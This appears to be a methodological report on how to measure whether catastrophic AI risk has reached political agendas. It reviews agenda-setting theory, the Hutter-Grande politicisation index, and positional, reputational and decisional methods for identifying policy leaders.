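# Whether AI risk has become a political issue, and how to measure it among policy leaders

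## What it means for a problem to be on a political agenda

A political agenda is the set of matters to which policymakers give serious attention at a given time. It includes only a few of the matters that could be on it, because ministers, legislators and officials have limited time. For years AI risk, the possibility that advanced artificial intelligence causes catastrophic harm, was rarely on political agendas, despite many warnings. In May 2023 several hundred researchers and executives, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI in the same class as pandemics and nuclear war. Much of the public was also uneasy about AI, but most legislators still did not see the danger as something for them to address.

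For more than fifty years, political scientists have studied the gap between how serious a problem is and how much attention it gets, usually in health care, poverty or pollution. They have found that seriousness is a poor guide to attention. Cairney (2011) attributes this to people having limited attention for an almost unlimited number of problems, in *Punctuated Equilibrium*, a textbook chapter on why policies stay the same for decades and then change abruptly. Anyone who wants action on one problem therefore has to persuade other people that it deserves their time more than its rivals do.

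### From condition to problem to issue

A condition is a state of affairs that people may dislike or fear without thinking that government should act on it. In his 1984 book on agendas, for which he interviewed health and transport officials in Washington, the political scientist John Kingdon wrote that a condition becomes a problem when "we come to believe that we should do something about" it. On Cairney's reading, Kingdon also thought that a solution had to be in sight. Poverty in the United States became a matter for public policy in the 1960s, even though the lives of the poor had not got worse, because people stopped regarding it as private misfortune and began to think that government could reduce it.

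With AI, people may well believe that someone should act without believing that action could work. AI risk is still a condition for a legislator who accepts that advanced systems might do terrible harm but supposes that no law would make a difference, perhaps because another country would build them anyway.

Someone has to turn a condition into a problem. *Framing the Problem* (Knaggård, 2013) traces how climate change became a political problem in Sweden and internationally between 1975 and 2007. Emission figures, temperature records and storms had little political meaning until people joined them into a story in which human emissions cause warming, warming threatens societies, and emissions must therefore fall. The story left open how to reduce them. Knaggård calls the people who tell such stories knowledge brokers. In this case they were mostly scientists, and Knaggård attributes their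 success mainly to persistence and access to policymakers, and also to credibility. The meteorologist Bert Bolin had strong connections to Sweden's Social Democratic government, and he and his colleagues could talk with civil servants and politicians through a series of official committees.

People can likewise explain an incident with an AI system in different ways. If an AI agent breaks into a company's computers, one official may blame weak cybersecurity and another a negligent developer. The incident is evidence of AI risk only to those who see it as a sign that people are losing the ability to control such systems.

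A problem becomes an issue when groups contend over it. Roger Cobb and Charles Elder, who did much of the early work on agendas, defined an issue in their 1972 book as a conflict between identifiable groups over the distribution of positions or resources, according to *Issue creation and agenda content* (2021), a reader's online notes on the book. According to the same notes, an initiator has to turn the problem into an issue, and new technology can prompt this by raising questions nobody had discussed before. The sequence from condition to problem to issue takes its first step from Kingdon and its second from Cobb and Elder. Cairney reverses the last two terms, so that an issue is anything people debate in politics and a problem is an issue that awaits a solution.

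Definitions of a political issue that require conflict fit AI risk imperfectly, since hardly anyone favours a catastrophe. Political scientists call an issue a valence issue when only one position on it is legitimate, as with child abuse. Cairney points out that even then, people disagree about who is responsible and what to do. A problem therefore counts as a political issue, even if it doesn't divide the parties, when leaders recognise it, discuss it seriously and take public positions on it, and many kinds of participants join in.

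### The public, governmental and decision agendas

*The Politics of Agenda-Building* (Cobb and Elder, 1971) distinguishes two meanings of "agenda". The broad one is the range of controversies that people regard as legitimate concerns meriting the polity's attention. The narrow one is a set of concrete items that a particular body has scheduled for active and serious consideration, such as a legislative calendar or a court docket. Cobb, Jennie-Keith Ross and Marc Ross (1976) called the broad one the public agenda. An issue is on the public agenda when a community widely regards it as deserving government attention. Worry alone is not enough, since people can dread old age without expecting the government to do anything about it.

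Kingdon also distinguished between the governmental agenda and the decision agenda within it. The governmental agenda is the set of subjects to which officials, and the people outside government who work closely with them, are paying serious attention at a given time. The decision agenda is the smaller set of subjects "up for an active decision", for example through a scheduled vote or a rule that an agency is drafting. A series of well-attended committee hearings on AI risk would be evidence that it is on the governmental agenda. Something like a scheduled vote on a bill would be needed to put it on the decision agenda.

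The European Union's handling of obesity shows how far these agendas can diverge. The harm from being overweight had long been apparent when the European Commission launched a forum for industry, consumer and health groups in 2005 and published a consultation paper on 8 December that year. Obesity was now on the governmental agenda. It moved closer to a decision in May 2007, when the Commission released a White Paper with more concrete proposals, which the Council of Ministers and the European Parliament embraced. According to *Agenda-setting*, a textbook chapter on EU politics, this all happened within health policy circles, without much public attention. Measuring political attention only by obesity's rise in opinion polls would therefore have missed these developments.

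Cobb, Ross and Ross described three ways a matter can reach the political agenda. In inside access, it arises within government and stays there. In outside initiative, groups in society seek public attention first and then official attention, as French farmers did when they rode tractors into Paris in April 2010 over falling grain prices. In mobilization, policymakers take up a matter and then seek public support for it. AI risk could reach the agenda in any of these ways. Outside initiative can be seen in protests and polls, but inside access may leave little evidence beyond consultation papers and participants' memories, which is a reason to ask policy leaders directly what their colleagues are discussing.

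Issues move slowly from the public agenda to an official one. Cobb and Elder held that institutional agendas always lag behind, and that the lag grows in times of depression, war or technological change. They argued this from theory, without measurements, and listed several obstacles. Old items keep coming back and take up the time. A new item needs the support of at least some key decision makers, who have their own priorities. Some subjects also seem to lie outside the proper business of government. Many Americans long saw federal aid to education this way, which for decades prevented serious consideration of its merits. AI risk, which most legislators had encountered only in films and which arose from the products of private companies, plausibly faced all of these obstacles.

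### What counts as AI risk

Legislators talk about AI for many reasons, so finding out whether AI risk is on their agendas requires a definition of the term. Here, AI risk means the risk that advanced AI causes catastrophic harm through misuse or loss of control. Misuse would include a group using AI to design a pathogen or bring down a country's power grid. Ordinary fraud with an AI-written email would not qualify, because the harm is too small.

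Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot reliably correct or stop them. The worry is about systems that pursue an aim through many steps and get around people's means of stopping them. This excludes a chatbot that gives a wrong answer or a faulty program that its operator can switch off. Loss of control can happen on a small scale and do little damage, but such an incident is relevant to AI risk to the extent that it makes a larger failure more likely or easier to foresee.

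Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that beats every grandmaster doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. People who fear loss of control often fear superintelligence most, because its makers would be trying to restrain something better than they are at planning and persuasion. But the two ideas are separate, since a much weaker system could also escape its operators' control, and an owner could catastrophically misuse a superintelligence that obeyed perfectly.

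Legislators also argue about other AI issues, including lost jobs, the electricity that data centres consume, deepfakes (fabricated images, video or audio of real people), children's safety with chatbots and the race with China. The definition of AI risk excludes these issues, but not because they are less important, and voters may care more about any of them. Some of them overlap with AI risk. For example, a senator who complains that competition with China is pushing companies to release systems they cannot control is talking about AI risk, while one who wants more chip factories so that America stays ahead is talking about industrial policy.

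The distinction between AI and AI risk makes a large difference to any count. Suppose, with made-up figures, that members of a legislature mention AI in 400 speeches in a year: 120 about jobs, 90 about data centres, 70 about deepfakes, 60 about children, 45 about China and 15 about catastrophic misuse or loss of control. A keyword search for AI would return all 400, though fewer than 4 per cent concern AI risk. If a fight over electricity bills doubles the total the next year, the search will return 800 speeches, but the number on AI risk may still be 15. A keyword search can also miss relevant speeches, such as when a member describes rogue software or an engineered plague without using the term AI. Somebody therefore has to read the speeches and note what harm each speaker has in mind.

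There is some evidence that public attention influences policymakers on some AI subjects but not others. Signé (2026), in the Brookings Institution report *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, describes a 2024 study in which Schiff examined whether public attention to AI on social media shapes what Congress pays attention to. Schiff found that policymakers followed the public on AI in general. The effect held for AI's economic side but was absent for its ethical side, even though policymakers' own attention to ethics was growing. Because AI ethics and AI risk are different subjects, the study doesn't establish whether public alarm about catastrophe influences Congress. It does show that a single measure for "AI" can hide differences between the subjects it covers.

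### Public concern, expert warnings and legislation

Opinion polls cannot establish whether AI risk is on the governmental agenda. Obesity received official attention in Brussels without much public interest, and strong public interest can also lead to no action. In 1972 the economist Anthony Downs described a cycle, which Cairney sets out, in which public attention rises suddenly with the hope of a quick fix, falls once people learn what the fix would cost them, and then moves to another problem, whether or not the first has been solved. New government bodies created at the peak often outlive it. A poll at the height of an AI scare could therefore overstate lasting political interest, and a poll two years later could miss an agency that was still working on the problem.

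Downs's cycle begins with the pre-problem stage, when a danger alarms experts but has not yet caught the public's attention. AI risk in the 2010s fits this description fairly well, except that the experts disagreed about how serious the danger was. More agreement probably would not have been enough to put it on the political agenda. The scientists in Knaggård's study had to gain access to meetings of officials and politicians and keep taking part for years. Legislators can also take up a question because experts disagree about it.

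Interested parties may also keep a problem from being discussed. The food industry, for example, had little to gain from a debate about obesity and wanted to keep it off the EU's agenda. Cobb and Elder use Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz's term "nondecision" for the process by which demands for change fail before they reach anyone with the power to act on them. Signé reports an argument by Khanal and colleagues (2025) that the largest technology companies help choose which AI questions get attention, for instance by highlighting the regulation of generative AI over the ethics of AI. If they are right, the absence of AI risk from a legislature's agenda is weak evidence that its members have considered the danger and dismissed it.

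Legislation comes later, if at all. Cobb and Elder recall that medical care kept returning to the agenda of the US Congress throughout the 1950s and early 1960s before a law passed. Anyone who measured agenda status by new laws would have missed the issue for a decade. More recent research separates proposing a policy from adopting it. In the model of Herweg and colleagues (2015), which Signé summarises, one opportunity produces a proposal and another determines whether it is adopted, with vetoes and party numbers affecting the second. Øvald (2024) revised the model, arguing that the first opportunity produces only a commitment to act, which coalitions still have to bargain over.

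Policy on an issue can also change while the issue stays off senior leaders' agendas. In Cairney's account, small communities of officials and specialists make most public policy, handling it as a technical question at a level that ministers and presidents seldom look at. A standard for testing AI systems could take effect this way and bind every large developer while few legislators knew it existed.

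## Four tests of a political issue and how to score them

The definition of a political issue has four parts: recognition, serious discussion, public positions and breadth of involvement. Each part can be tested separately and scored 0, 1 or 2 for a defined group of leaders, such as the members of one parliament, over a stated period.

The test of recognition is based on Kingdon's distinction between a condition and a problem, and the test of serious discussion on his idea of a governmental agenda. The test of public positions draws mostly on Cobb and Elder, who held that an issue needs contending groups. The test of breadth comes from E. E. Schattschneider, an American political scientist whose 1960 book explained political outcomes by how many people join a conflict. No established instrument seems to combine all four tests. The combination and its scale are new, and nobody has yet checked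 whether two people scoring the same evidence would agree.

| Test | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition | No leader says that the danger is real and is government's business | Some leaders say so, but fewer than a quarter of the group | A quarter or more say so, or the group adopts the view in a formal statement |
| Serious discussion | Passing remarks only | A single hearing, briefing or piece of staff work on the danger | A series of these, or staff with a continuing assignment |
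| Public positions | No named leader says on the record what government should or should not do | One or two leaders take a position on a specific measure, or any number do so in general terms | Three or more leaders commit themselves for or against a specific measure |
| Breadth | None of these: several parties, several institutions, several outside groups | One or two of the three | All three |

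The cut-off of a quarter is a convention, and a third would have been just as defensible. It is a higher bar than the one for public positions because politicians lose little by agreeing that a danger exists, whereas backing or opposing a bill can lose them votes and donations. Meetings between governments have no parties, so there the breadth test requires governments with differing interests instead.

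A problem counts as a political issue when it scores at least 1 on every test. Adding the scores together would be misleading, because a problem with 2 for recognition, positions and breadth but 0 for serious discussion would total 6 out of 8 even if no office had spent an hour on it. If the evidence for a test is missing, the score is left blank rather than set to 0. For example, an anonymous survey doesn't show what leaders have said on the record, so it can't be used to score public positions. Whether anyone has scheduled a decision is recorded separately as yes or no.

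### Evidence that meets the tests

Recognition means accepting both that the danger is real and that the state should deal with it. A minister who says that advanced AI could escape human control, and that preventing this is the state's job, meets both conditions. One who says that the danger is real but that engineers should deal with it meets only the first. A legislator who calls AI frightening because of deepfakes has recognised a different problem, and one who remarks that "experts are worried" has not said whether she agrees with them. Statements made in a confidential interview also count, and may be better evidence than a speech because the speaker isn't trying to impress voters.

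Serious discussion takes working time that leaders and their staff could have spent on something else, such as a two-hour hearing on whether companies can reliably shut down their own systems, a classified briefing on AI-designed pathogens, or a month that an adviser spends drafting options for a minister. A hearing's title is a poor guide to what was discussed. A hearing called "The Future of AI" may include one question about catastrophe and forty about jobs and chip factories, in which case the one question counts as a passing remark. Joining a caucus that never meets or posing for a photograph with a chief executive doesn't count, because it takes almost no time. Much of the work happens in private, as it did with obesity in Brussels, so a search of public records will tend to give too low a score.

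To count as a public position, a statement or vote must be on the record, come from a named person and show what that person thinks government should do. An official's anonymous remark to a newspaper doesn't count, because nobody can hold the official to it. "We must take the risks of AI seriously" doesn't count either, because a person could say it and then support any policy. A recorded vote on a licensing bill would count, as would a signed letter asking for a treaty or a speech against one. A company executive's promise that her own firm will be careful would not count, because it doesn't address what government should do.

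Breadth depends more on the variety of participants than on their number. Twenty signatures from members of four parties, a regulator and a trade union show more breadth than two hundred from one party. Several think tanks that share a funder and a message should count as one outside group. Counting speeches can also overstate breadth, because a few kinds of politician may be making most of them. Lobo and Karremans, in *Revisiting the politicization of the EU*, report research by Rauh and De Wilde (2018), who used automated analysis on more than 2.5 million speeches in the parliaments of Britain, Germany, the Netherlands and Spain. Governing parties accounted for almost all the attention to the EU, while opposition parties tended to avoid the subject, especially as elections drew near.

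### Attention or conflict

Scholars disagree about whether an issue needs opponents. Kingdon thought serious attention from officials was enough, whether or not they disagreed. Schattschneider, like Cobb and Elder, treated conflict as central. He claimed that the "number of people involved in any conflict determines what happens" (quoted in Grande and Hutter 2015, *Authority transfer or membership conflict?*). On this view, an issue becomes more political as the fight spreads beyond the people who started it.

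Conflict is useful evidence that an issue has become political, but a test that required it would misclassify some issues. Opponents tend to appear once a proposal threatens somebody's money or freedom, so their arrival suggests that people expect something to happen. Agreement can be weaker evidence, because a parliament could resolve unanimously that an AI catastrophe would be terrible without anyone having to give anything up. Under a test that required conflict, however, a danger that ministers, opposition leaders and companies all worked on together would not count as a political issue until they fell out. People could also manufacture a political issue by quarrelling about a danger, even if nobody was doing serious work on it.

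The four tests mostly follow Kingdon in requiring attention. They also include Schattschneider's spread of participants, but they don't require hostility between those participants. Whether leaders oppose one another is still worth recording alongside the scores, and research on the European Union offers a way to measure it.

### The politicisation index

Researchers who study European integration say an issue is politicised when ministers and diplomats once settled it among themselves but it becomes a subject of wider public conflict. Most now divide politicisation into three parts. Salience is how visible the issue is in public debate. Polarisation is how intensely people disagree, and it is greatest when two equally strong camps hold opposite positions. Actor expansion is how much people outside the executive have joined the debate.

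Hutter and Grande (2014), in *Politicizing Europe in the National Electoral Arena*, combined the three parts in a single index. Grande and Hutter give the formula as:

**politicisation = salience × (actor expansion + polarisation)**

The index multiplies the other two by salience because, in their view, an issue that nobody debates in public can be politicised very little, if at all. An issue with zero salience therefore scores zero, even if a few officials disagree bitterly in private.

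They applied the formula to 86 national debates about treaties and EU membership in Austria, Britain, France, Germany, Sweden and Switzerland between the early 1970s and the late 2000s. For each debate they identified the main formal steps, such as the opening of negotiations or the signing of a treaty, and collected newspaper articles published from two weeks before each step to one week after it. Coders reduced the text to "core sentences", each with a subject, an object and the relation between them, such as "The opposition leader rejects the treaty". The study uses about 17,000 of these.

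Actor expansion is the share of statements that come from outside the executive, for example from opposition leaders, parliamentary spokespeople or civil society groups. It runs from 0 to 1, as does polarisation, so the bracket cannot exceed 2. Salience is the average number of articles coded per selected day. It has no upper limit, so the index has none either. Across the 86 debates, the index averaged 0.26. The highest value was 1.87, for the French debate on the Maastricht Treaty, which must therefore have had a salience of at least 0.93 articles a day.

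Election studies measure salience differently. Hutter (2016), in *Methodological Appendix*, uses the share of all coded sentences in a campaign that concern European integration. With salience expressed as a proportion, the index would run from 0 to 2. Index values from a treaty debate and an election campaign are therefore in different units and not directly comparable. Even within one kind of study, entering 8 per cent as 8 instead of 0.08 makes the result a hundred times too large.

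Grande and Hutter call a debate politicised if its score exceeds their average of 0.26, and exceptionally politicised if its score is more than one standard deviation above that average, meaning above 0.62. Their sample contains only debates about Europe, so these thresholds can be used to rank those debates against one another but not to compare Europe with taxes or crime.

For AI risk, a comparison with other issues would be more useful, and *Politicising immigration in times of crisis* provides a model. It covers 61 election campaigns in 15 European countries and bases its thresholds on the average across 17 categories of issue. An issue above the upper threshold was usually among the top three in its campaign. Before 2015, immigration was more polarised than the average issue but not very salient. In Greece's September 2015 election, the EU bailout overshadowed immigration, even though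 Greece was one of the two countries where most refugees were entering Europe. Immigration became a major issue in Poland, which was much less affected. A recession could similarly overshadow a large AI incident in an election if both happened at the same time.

The immigration study also leaves out actor expansion and multiplies salience by polarisation alone. That may suit campaigns, where parties do most of the talking, but it would work badly for AI risk, because any issue on which all the parties agreed would score zero, however much they discussed it. Lobo and Karremans complain that studies of EU politicisation are hard to compare because they use different measures. Some rely mainly on salience, and others also measure how speakers frame the subject.

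### How agreement and a party split score

To see how these formulas differ, suppose three countries each debate a bill to license the most capable AI systems. In all three, salience is 0.5 articles a day.

In the first country, 60 per cent of statements come from outside the executive, and 95 per cent of all statements favour the bill. In the second, the same share comes from outside the executive, but the two main parties disagree sharply over the bill and statements are evenly split. In the third, ministers are equally divided, but only 10 per cent of statements come from outside the executive.

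The polarisation measure, which Taylor and Herman devised in 1971 for party systems, is essentially a variance. Each statement scores +1 if it favours the bill and −1 if it opposes it. If 95 per cent of statements are in favour, the average is 0.9 and the variance is 1 − 0.9², or 0.19. The variance reaches its maximum of 1 when statements are evenly split and the average is 0.

| Invented debate | Actor expansion | Polarisation | Full index | Salience × polarisation |
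|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide agreement | 0.6 | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| Party split | 0.6 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Split among ministers | 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The party split scores twice as high as the wide agreement on the full index. If these had been debates in Grande and Hutter's sample, the agreement would have counted as politicised and the party split as exceptionally politicised. Without actor expansion, the party split scores about five times as high as the agreement, and the split among ministers gets the same score as a fight that involves the whole country.

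A quarrel among ministers also gets a higher value on the full index than a broad and friendly debate, because the formula adds polarisation to actor expansion, so a high value for one can make up for a low value for the other. This may be acceptable for measuring how much conflict there is, but it is a serious flaw for measuring whether AI risk has spread beyond a small circle. Actor expansion is also a share of statements, so a single talkative opposition leader could raise it alone. The breadth test avoids both problems by counting kinds of participant and keeping its score separate. The first two countries would get the same breadth score if the same kinds of participant took part in each, and the third would get a lower one.

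The three parts of the index tend to rise together, but loosely. Across the 86 debates, salience had a correlation of 0.37 with polarisation and 0.42 with actor expansion, while polarisation and actor expansion had a correlation of 0.64 with each other. Squaring the first figure gives about 0.14, so salience accounts for only about a seventh of the variation in polarisation. Counting newspaper articles about AI risk would measure its salience, but would be a poor substitute for finding out who is involved and what they want.

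The same data weaken the case for treating conflict as the defining feature of a political issue. Under the Maastricht Treaty, Germany stood to give up the D-Mark for a common currency. Yet Grande and Hutter found that the German debate was considerably less politicised than the debates in France and Britain. It seems implausible that giving up the national currency was a minor political matter in Germany.

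Much of the conflict also depended on how a country made decisions. Debates with a national referendum averaged 1.01 on the index, compared with 0.16 for the rest. Whether there was a referendum explained more than half of the variation between debates. Only ten of the 86 debates had one, and governments may have called referendums partly because a matter was already contentious, so the referendums may not have caused all of the difference. But a danger that a government handles by regulation could easily produce less public conflict than one it puts to voters, even if officials take both equally seriously. This is a reason to ask about scheduled decisions separately.

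### Opposition and party lines

A leader who opposes action on AI risk has still taken a public position. Suppose a senator says on the record that government should leave AI developers alone because talk of extinction is a fantasy. She adds nothing to the first score because she has not recognised the danger, but she adds as much to the score for public positions as a colleague who wants a ban. She has judged that the question needs an answer, and voters and companies can hold her to her answer.

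Leaving opponents out would also turn the test into a measure of how popular regulation is. If ten senators support a licensing bill and ten speak against it, counting only supporters gives the same result as if no one had objected. Opposition is often the first sign that a proposal has become serious enough to worry someone. However, a general call to keep government out of technology counts only if the speaker connects it with catastrophic harm or with a measure meant to prevent it. A committee chair who never schedules a hearing has not taken a position, since he may be indifferent or busy.

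Policy leaders can disagree about an issue without dividing along party lines. If half the members of each party in a legislature want to prohibit superintelligence and half do not, polarisation across individual members is 1, the maximum. But the two parties' average positions are identical, so a researcher who used party averages would put polarisation at 0 and might report that the subject was uncontroversial. The dispute may also be between a legislature and a president, between national and state governments, or between a defence ministry that wants new systems quickly and a regulator that wants to test them first.

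Grande and Hutter note that European questions often divide mainstream parties internally, and that scholars expect those parties to play the questions down to avoid infighting and losing voters. If AI risk divides parties similarly, their leaders may say little about it in campaigns while their members argue about it in committee. AI risk could then score high on serious discussion and breadth in a year when no party manifesto mentioned it.

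## Three ways of deciding who counts as a policy leader

The recognition score depends on what share of a group of leaders accepts the danger, and therefore on who belongs to the group. A parliament's list of members is public, but nobody keeps a register of policy leaders, a term that covers anyone in or out of government with regular and substantial influence on public decisions in a field. Pollsters can draw voters at random from a known population, but Hoffmann-Lange explains in *Methods of Elite Identification* (2018) that people who study leaders start without knowing how many there are and have to identify them as part of the research.

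Researchers identify policy leaders in three main ways. The positional method selects people by the offices they hold, the reputational method selects those whom informed people name as influential, and the decisional method selects those who took part in particular decisions. The choice of method can change the result. Suppose 30 of a country's 200 most senior office-holders say AI risk is real and is government's business, as do 24 of the 40 people who worked on its recent AI bills. Recognition would then score 1 under the positional method (15 per cent) and 2 under the decisional method (60 per cent).

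### The positional method

A researcher who uses the positional method starts with the budget, which determines roughly how many people the study can include. Past studies have ranged from a few hundred people to 5,000 or more. The researcher then chooses sectors of society, such as politics, business and the media, selects the most important organisations in each and the top posts in those organisations, and finds out who holds them.

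In 1995 a team studying Germany's national elite listed 4,587 positions across 14 sectors. Some people held more than one, so the list contained 3,941 individuals. The team interviewed 2,341 of them, a response rate of 59.4 per cent. That is respectable for busy people, but the 1,600 who were not interviewed might have answered differently.

The main advantage of this method is that another team can follow the same written rules and get nearly the same list. Researchers can also apply it to the past, as Wolfgang Zapf did when he followed German elites from 1919 to 1961 through three changes of regime. Most offices outlast their holders, so researchers can compare the people who held the same posts at two dates.

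Choosing the sectors requires a prior view of where power lies. The sociologist C. Wright Mills thought that the heads of the executive branch, the big corporations and the armed forces governed the United States in the 1950s, so a study based on his view could cover only those three groups. Most researchers now also include the civil service, the media, universities, business associations and trade unions. Researchers studying AI policy would have to decide whether to treat AI companies as a separate sector or include a few of them with other corporations, such as banks and carmakers.

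Office is also an imperfect guide to influence. Some people hold a powerful post without using its powers, and others have influence because they are well informed, know the right people or bargain well. Hoffmann-Lange adds that when researchers pool several sectors without weighting them, the result depends on how many respondents come from each sector. If 10 per cent of 300 business executives and half of 100 legislators recognise AI risk, the pooled figure is 20 per cent. With 100 executives and 300 legislators, it would be 40 per cent. Reporting each sector separately avoids this problem.

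### The reputational method

Before he became a sociologist, Floyd Hunter ran a neighbourhood club for underprivileged boys in Atlanta. He noticed that important policies seemed to appear suddenly, without most citizens knowing who was behind them. For *Community Power Structure* (1953), he returned to the city and asked people who was running it. Domhoff's *Atlanta*, a spirited defence of the study, describes Hunter's method.

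Hunter collected 175 names of business, government, civic and society leaders from local organisations and reporters. He then asked 14 people who knew Atlanta well to pick the top leaders from these names, and kept the 40 with the most votes. He managed to interview 27 of the 40 and asked them, among other things, who the most important leaders were. He added five people to his list because each received four or more nominations in these interviews. Most interviewees believed that a small number of people held power in the city, and that most of these were owners, executives and lawyers of its biggest businesses.

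Hunter got different answers depending on how he worded the question. A majority named the chairman of Coca-Cola as the most important leader in the city. But when Hunter asked who would be the best man to head a new policy committee, 21 of the 27 chose the chairman of the power company. The Coca-Cola chairman was busy with state and national affairs and left most local matters to his vice presidents and lawyers.

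In *Top Leadership, U.S.A.* (1959), Hunter tried the method on the whole country. He asked national associations to name five leaders with top influence on national policy, excluding elected and appointed officials. This produced a list of nearly 500 names, which he revised over several rounds of interviews between 1953 and 1958. Interviewees rated each name from 1 to 3, and 100 leaders received by far the most top ratings. Of these, 52 were politicians or political appointees and 23 were business leaders.

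Robert Dahl, a political scientist at Yale, wrote a scathing review of Hunter's study. Hunter had not explained how he combined the rounds of interviews or how he presented his lists, and it is hard to believe that busy national leaders worked through hundreds of names. He had also excluded politicians until the last two rounds, so their majority in the top 100 is hard to interpret.

Dahl's more basic objection was that a reputation for power doesn't prove that a person exercises power. In 1958, as Domhoff recounts in *Power Structure Research and the Hope for Democracy*, he called it astounding that neither Hunter nor Mills had "seriously attempted to examine an array of specific cases". Dahl also complained that no evidence could refute a determined believer in a ruling elite. Whenever one group of leaders turns out not to rule, the believer can suppose that another group secretly does.

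Later evidence from Atlanta was more favorable to Hunter. M. Kent Jennings, who was on Dahl's side of the argument, repeated the exercise for a 1964 book, and his list of reputed leaders included 23 of Hunter's top 27. Jennings also looked at what these people had done and found that most of them had been influential on at least one issue. This is fair evidence that, in one city, most people with a reputation for influence had some. Domhoff calls it a complete vindication, which seems too strong, since Jennings himself thought the method was less reliable than its supporters claimed and less misleading than its critics claimed.

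National politics is harder because people in a national capital tend to know who matters only in their own field, while a well-chosen informant in a city may know most of the people who matter. Hoffmann-Lange concludes that a national study would need many experts from many fields, and that relying on a few risks reproducing their subjective image of power. Asking only about AI policy reduces the difficulty but doesn't remove it, because an official who works on AI in hospitals may not know whom the defence committee listens to.

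### The decisional method

Dahl's own study, *Who Governs?* (1961), identified leaders by their influence on decisions. He used official records, newspapers, interviews and direct observation to trace what happened during the 1950s in several policy fields in New Haven, Connecticut, a city of about 160,000 people. He then counted how often each participant had got a proposal through or blocked one.

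This gave Dahl 50 top leaders and 1,063 lesser ones. Of the top 50, 27 had influenced only one decision, 20 had influenced more than one in a single field, and three had influenced decisions in more than one field. Only 32 of the lesser leaders, or 3 per cent, were active in more than one field. Only 11 of the top 50 came from the city's social and economic upper ranks. Hunter had found businessmen in charge of Atlanta, but Dahl concluded that in New Haven the mayor and his aides started new programmes and then persuaded business to support them.

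If national politics is even roughly as specialised, most political leaders won't have worked on AI policy, and a survey of leaders in general will get many uninformed answers. But surveying only specialists would be worse for this report's purpose, because AI risk becomes a political issue partly by spreading beyond the people who work on it, and a survey of only those people can't show whether it has spread.

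National governments also make far more decisions than New Haven did, and a few of those decisions can't represent the rest. A researcher who followed only export controls on AI chips would find trade officials and chipmakers, while one who followed a bill on children and chatbots would find parents' groups and school boards. Neither list would identify the leaders on AI policy as a whole, or the leaders on AI risk.

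A record of proposals and vetoes can also miss influence. For *Who Really Ruled in Dahl's New Haven?*, Domhoff went through the transcripts of Dahl's interviews. In one, a lawyer at the city's redevelopment agency told one of Dahl's assistants that nothing got done without the approval of the largest local bank. His opinion doesn't prove that the bank ran the city, but if he was right, the mayor's office would have learned not to propose anything the bank disliked. The bank would then have had nothing to veto, and Dahl would have credited the mayor with a string of successes.

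### Matters that never reach a decision

In *Decisions and Nondecisions*, Bachrach and Baratz (1963) turned this doubt into a general criticism. They argued that researchers who study decisions assume power is visible only when somebody decides something, and so overlook nondecisions, in which powerful people or settled habits keep a demand from coming up for decision.

Their example comes from a study of a small town whose school administrators had serious complaints. Rural values prevailed, the town settled everything by unanimous vote, and few of its leaders were professionals. The administrators could see that a complaint would fail, so they kept quiet. A researcher who studied the town's decisions about its schools would have found no sign of their complaints.

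A nondecision differs from a decision not to act. A committee that debates a bill to license the most capable AI systems and votes it down has made a decision, which a decisional study will record. If an adviser never drafts the bill because she is sure the chair would refuse to hear it, the study has no decision to record.

Bachrach and Baratz anticipated the objection that nobody can observe something that didn't happen, and replied that a researcher can still observe the grievance and the forces that suppress it. But Debnam (1975) argued in *Nondecisions and Power* that the concept of nondecisions had not become a useful tool, and that it confused covert control by particular people with a general bias in how a community works. The distinction matters for AI risk because a company that quietly talks a committee chair out of a hearing is exercising influence, while legislators who think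 of software as a matter for the commerce committee may just be following habit.

Interviews can partly distinguish the two. A survey could ask policy leaders whether, in the past year, they had considered a proposal on AI risk but dropped it before making it public, and why. "The chair would have killed it" and "we ran out of time" are very different reasons, but people may prefer to give the second when the first is true.

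### Combining the methods

Most decisional studies begin with a list of office-holders, drop those who took no part in the decisions, and add the names that come up in interviews. In *The Organizational State* (1987), Edward Laumann and David Knoke applied a version of this method to national energy and health policy in the United States. They listed organisations rather than people, drawing on congressional testimony, newspaper reports and registers of lobbyists. They then asked experts which organisations were missing and added any that received at least five nominations.

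About three quarters of the organisations in the two fields were private. Government bodies were at the core of each network, with the major interest groups around them and minor ones at the edge. A study limited to public officials would have missed most of the participants, though not the most central ones.

The rule of five nominations keeps out an expert's friends and personal favourites, but the number is arbitrary, and how strict it is depends on how many experts there are. Five nominations from 20 experts means a quarter of them agree, while five from 200 means one in 40 do. A higher threshold also gives a smaller elite, so anyone comparing two years has to keep both the threshold and the number of experts about the same.

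Combining methods is useful because they often identify different people. In a medium-sized West German city, Franz Urban Pappi (1984) found a correlation of only 0.43 between how central people were in the communication network and how powerful others thought they were. A study of Indonesia compared 1,178 holders of leading positions with 815 people whose names often appeared together in national newspapers. Only 22 per cent of the office-holders were on the newspaper list, which had more than twice the proportion of business and military figures and about half as many politicians. Part of the gap arose because the office-holders' list left out the leaders of civil society organisations. Even so, a list of AI policy leaders compiled from news archives would probably include too few politicians.

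### Four people in AI policy

Four hypothetical people in one capital show what these differences would mean for AI. The first chairs the committee that would handle a bill to license the most capable AI systems, but has no interest in AI. The second is a staff member who wrote most of the bill. The third is the head of policy at a large AI company, and the fourth is a university scientist whom several legislators call when they want something explained.

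| Person | Positional method | Decisional method, applied to the licensing bill | Reputational method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committee chair | Included | Missed, unless she votes on the bill or openly blocks it | Probably named, because of her office |
| Staff member | Missed, unless the list extends to staff | Included only if interviews reveal who wrote the bill | Named by colleagues, unknown to most outsiders |
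| Company policy chief | Missed if the list stops at chief executives | Included, through testimony or the lobbying register | Probably named |
| Scientist | Missed, unless she runs a major institution | Included if she testified, missed if she only took calls | Named by the legislators who call her |

The chair is the easiest of the four to leave out by mistake. A researcher who wants informed answers will be inclined to drop her, but she can stop the bill by never putting it on the calendar. Her indifference is also evidence about whether AI risk has become a political issue. A survey that includes the staff member and the scientist but not the chair will make the legislature look more concerned than it is.

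Nominations can produce a biased sample if the question is poorly worded. If people are asked who is influential on AI risk, they will mostly name those who already talk about it, and a sample built from their answers is bound to show that leaders recognise the danger. Famous scientists may also be nominated by people who have seen them on television but never consulted them.

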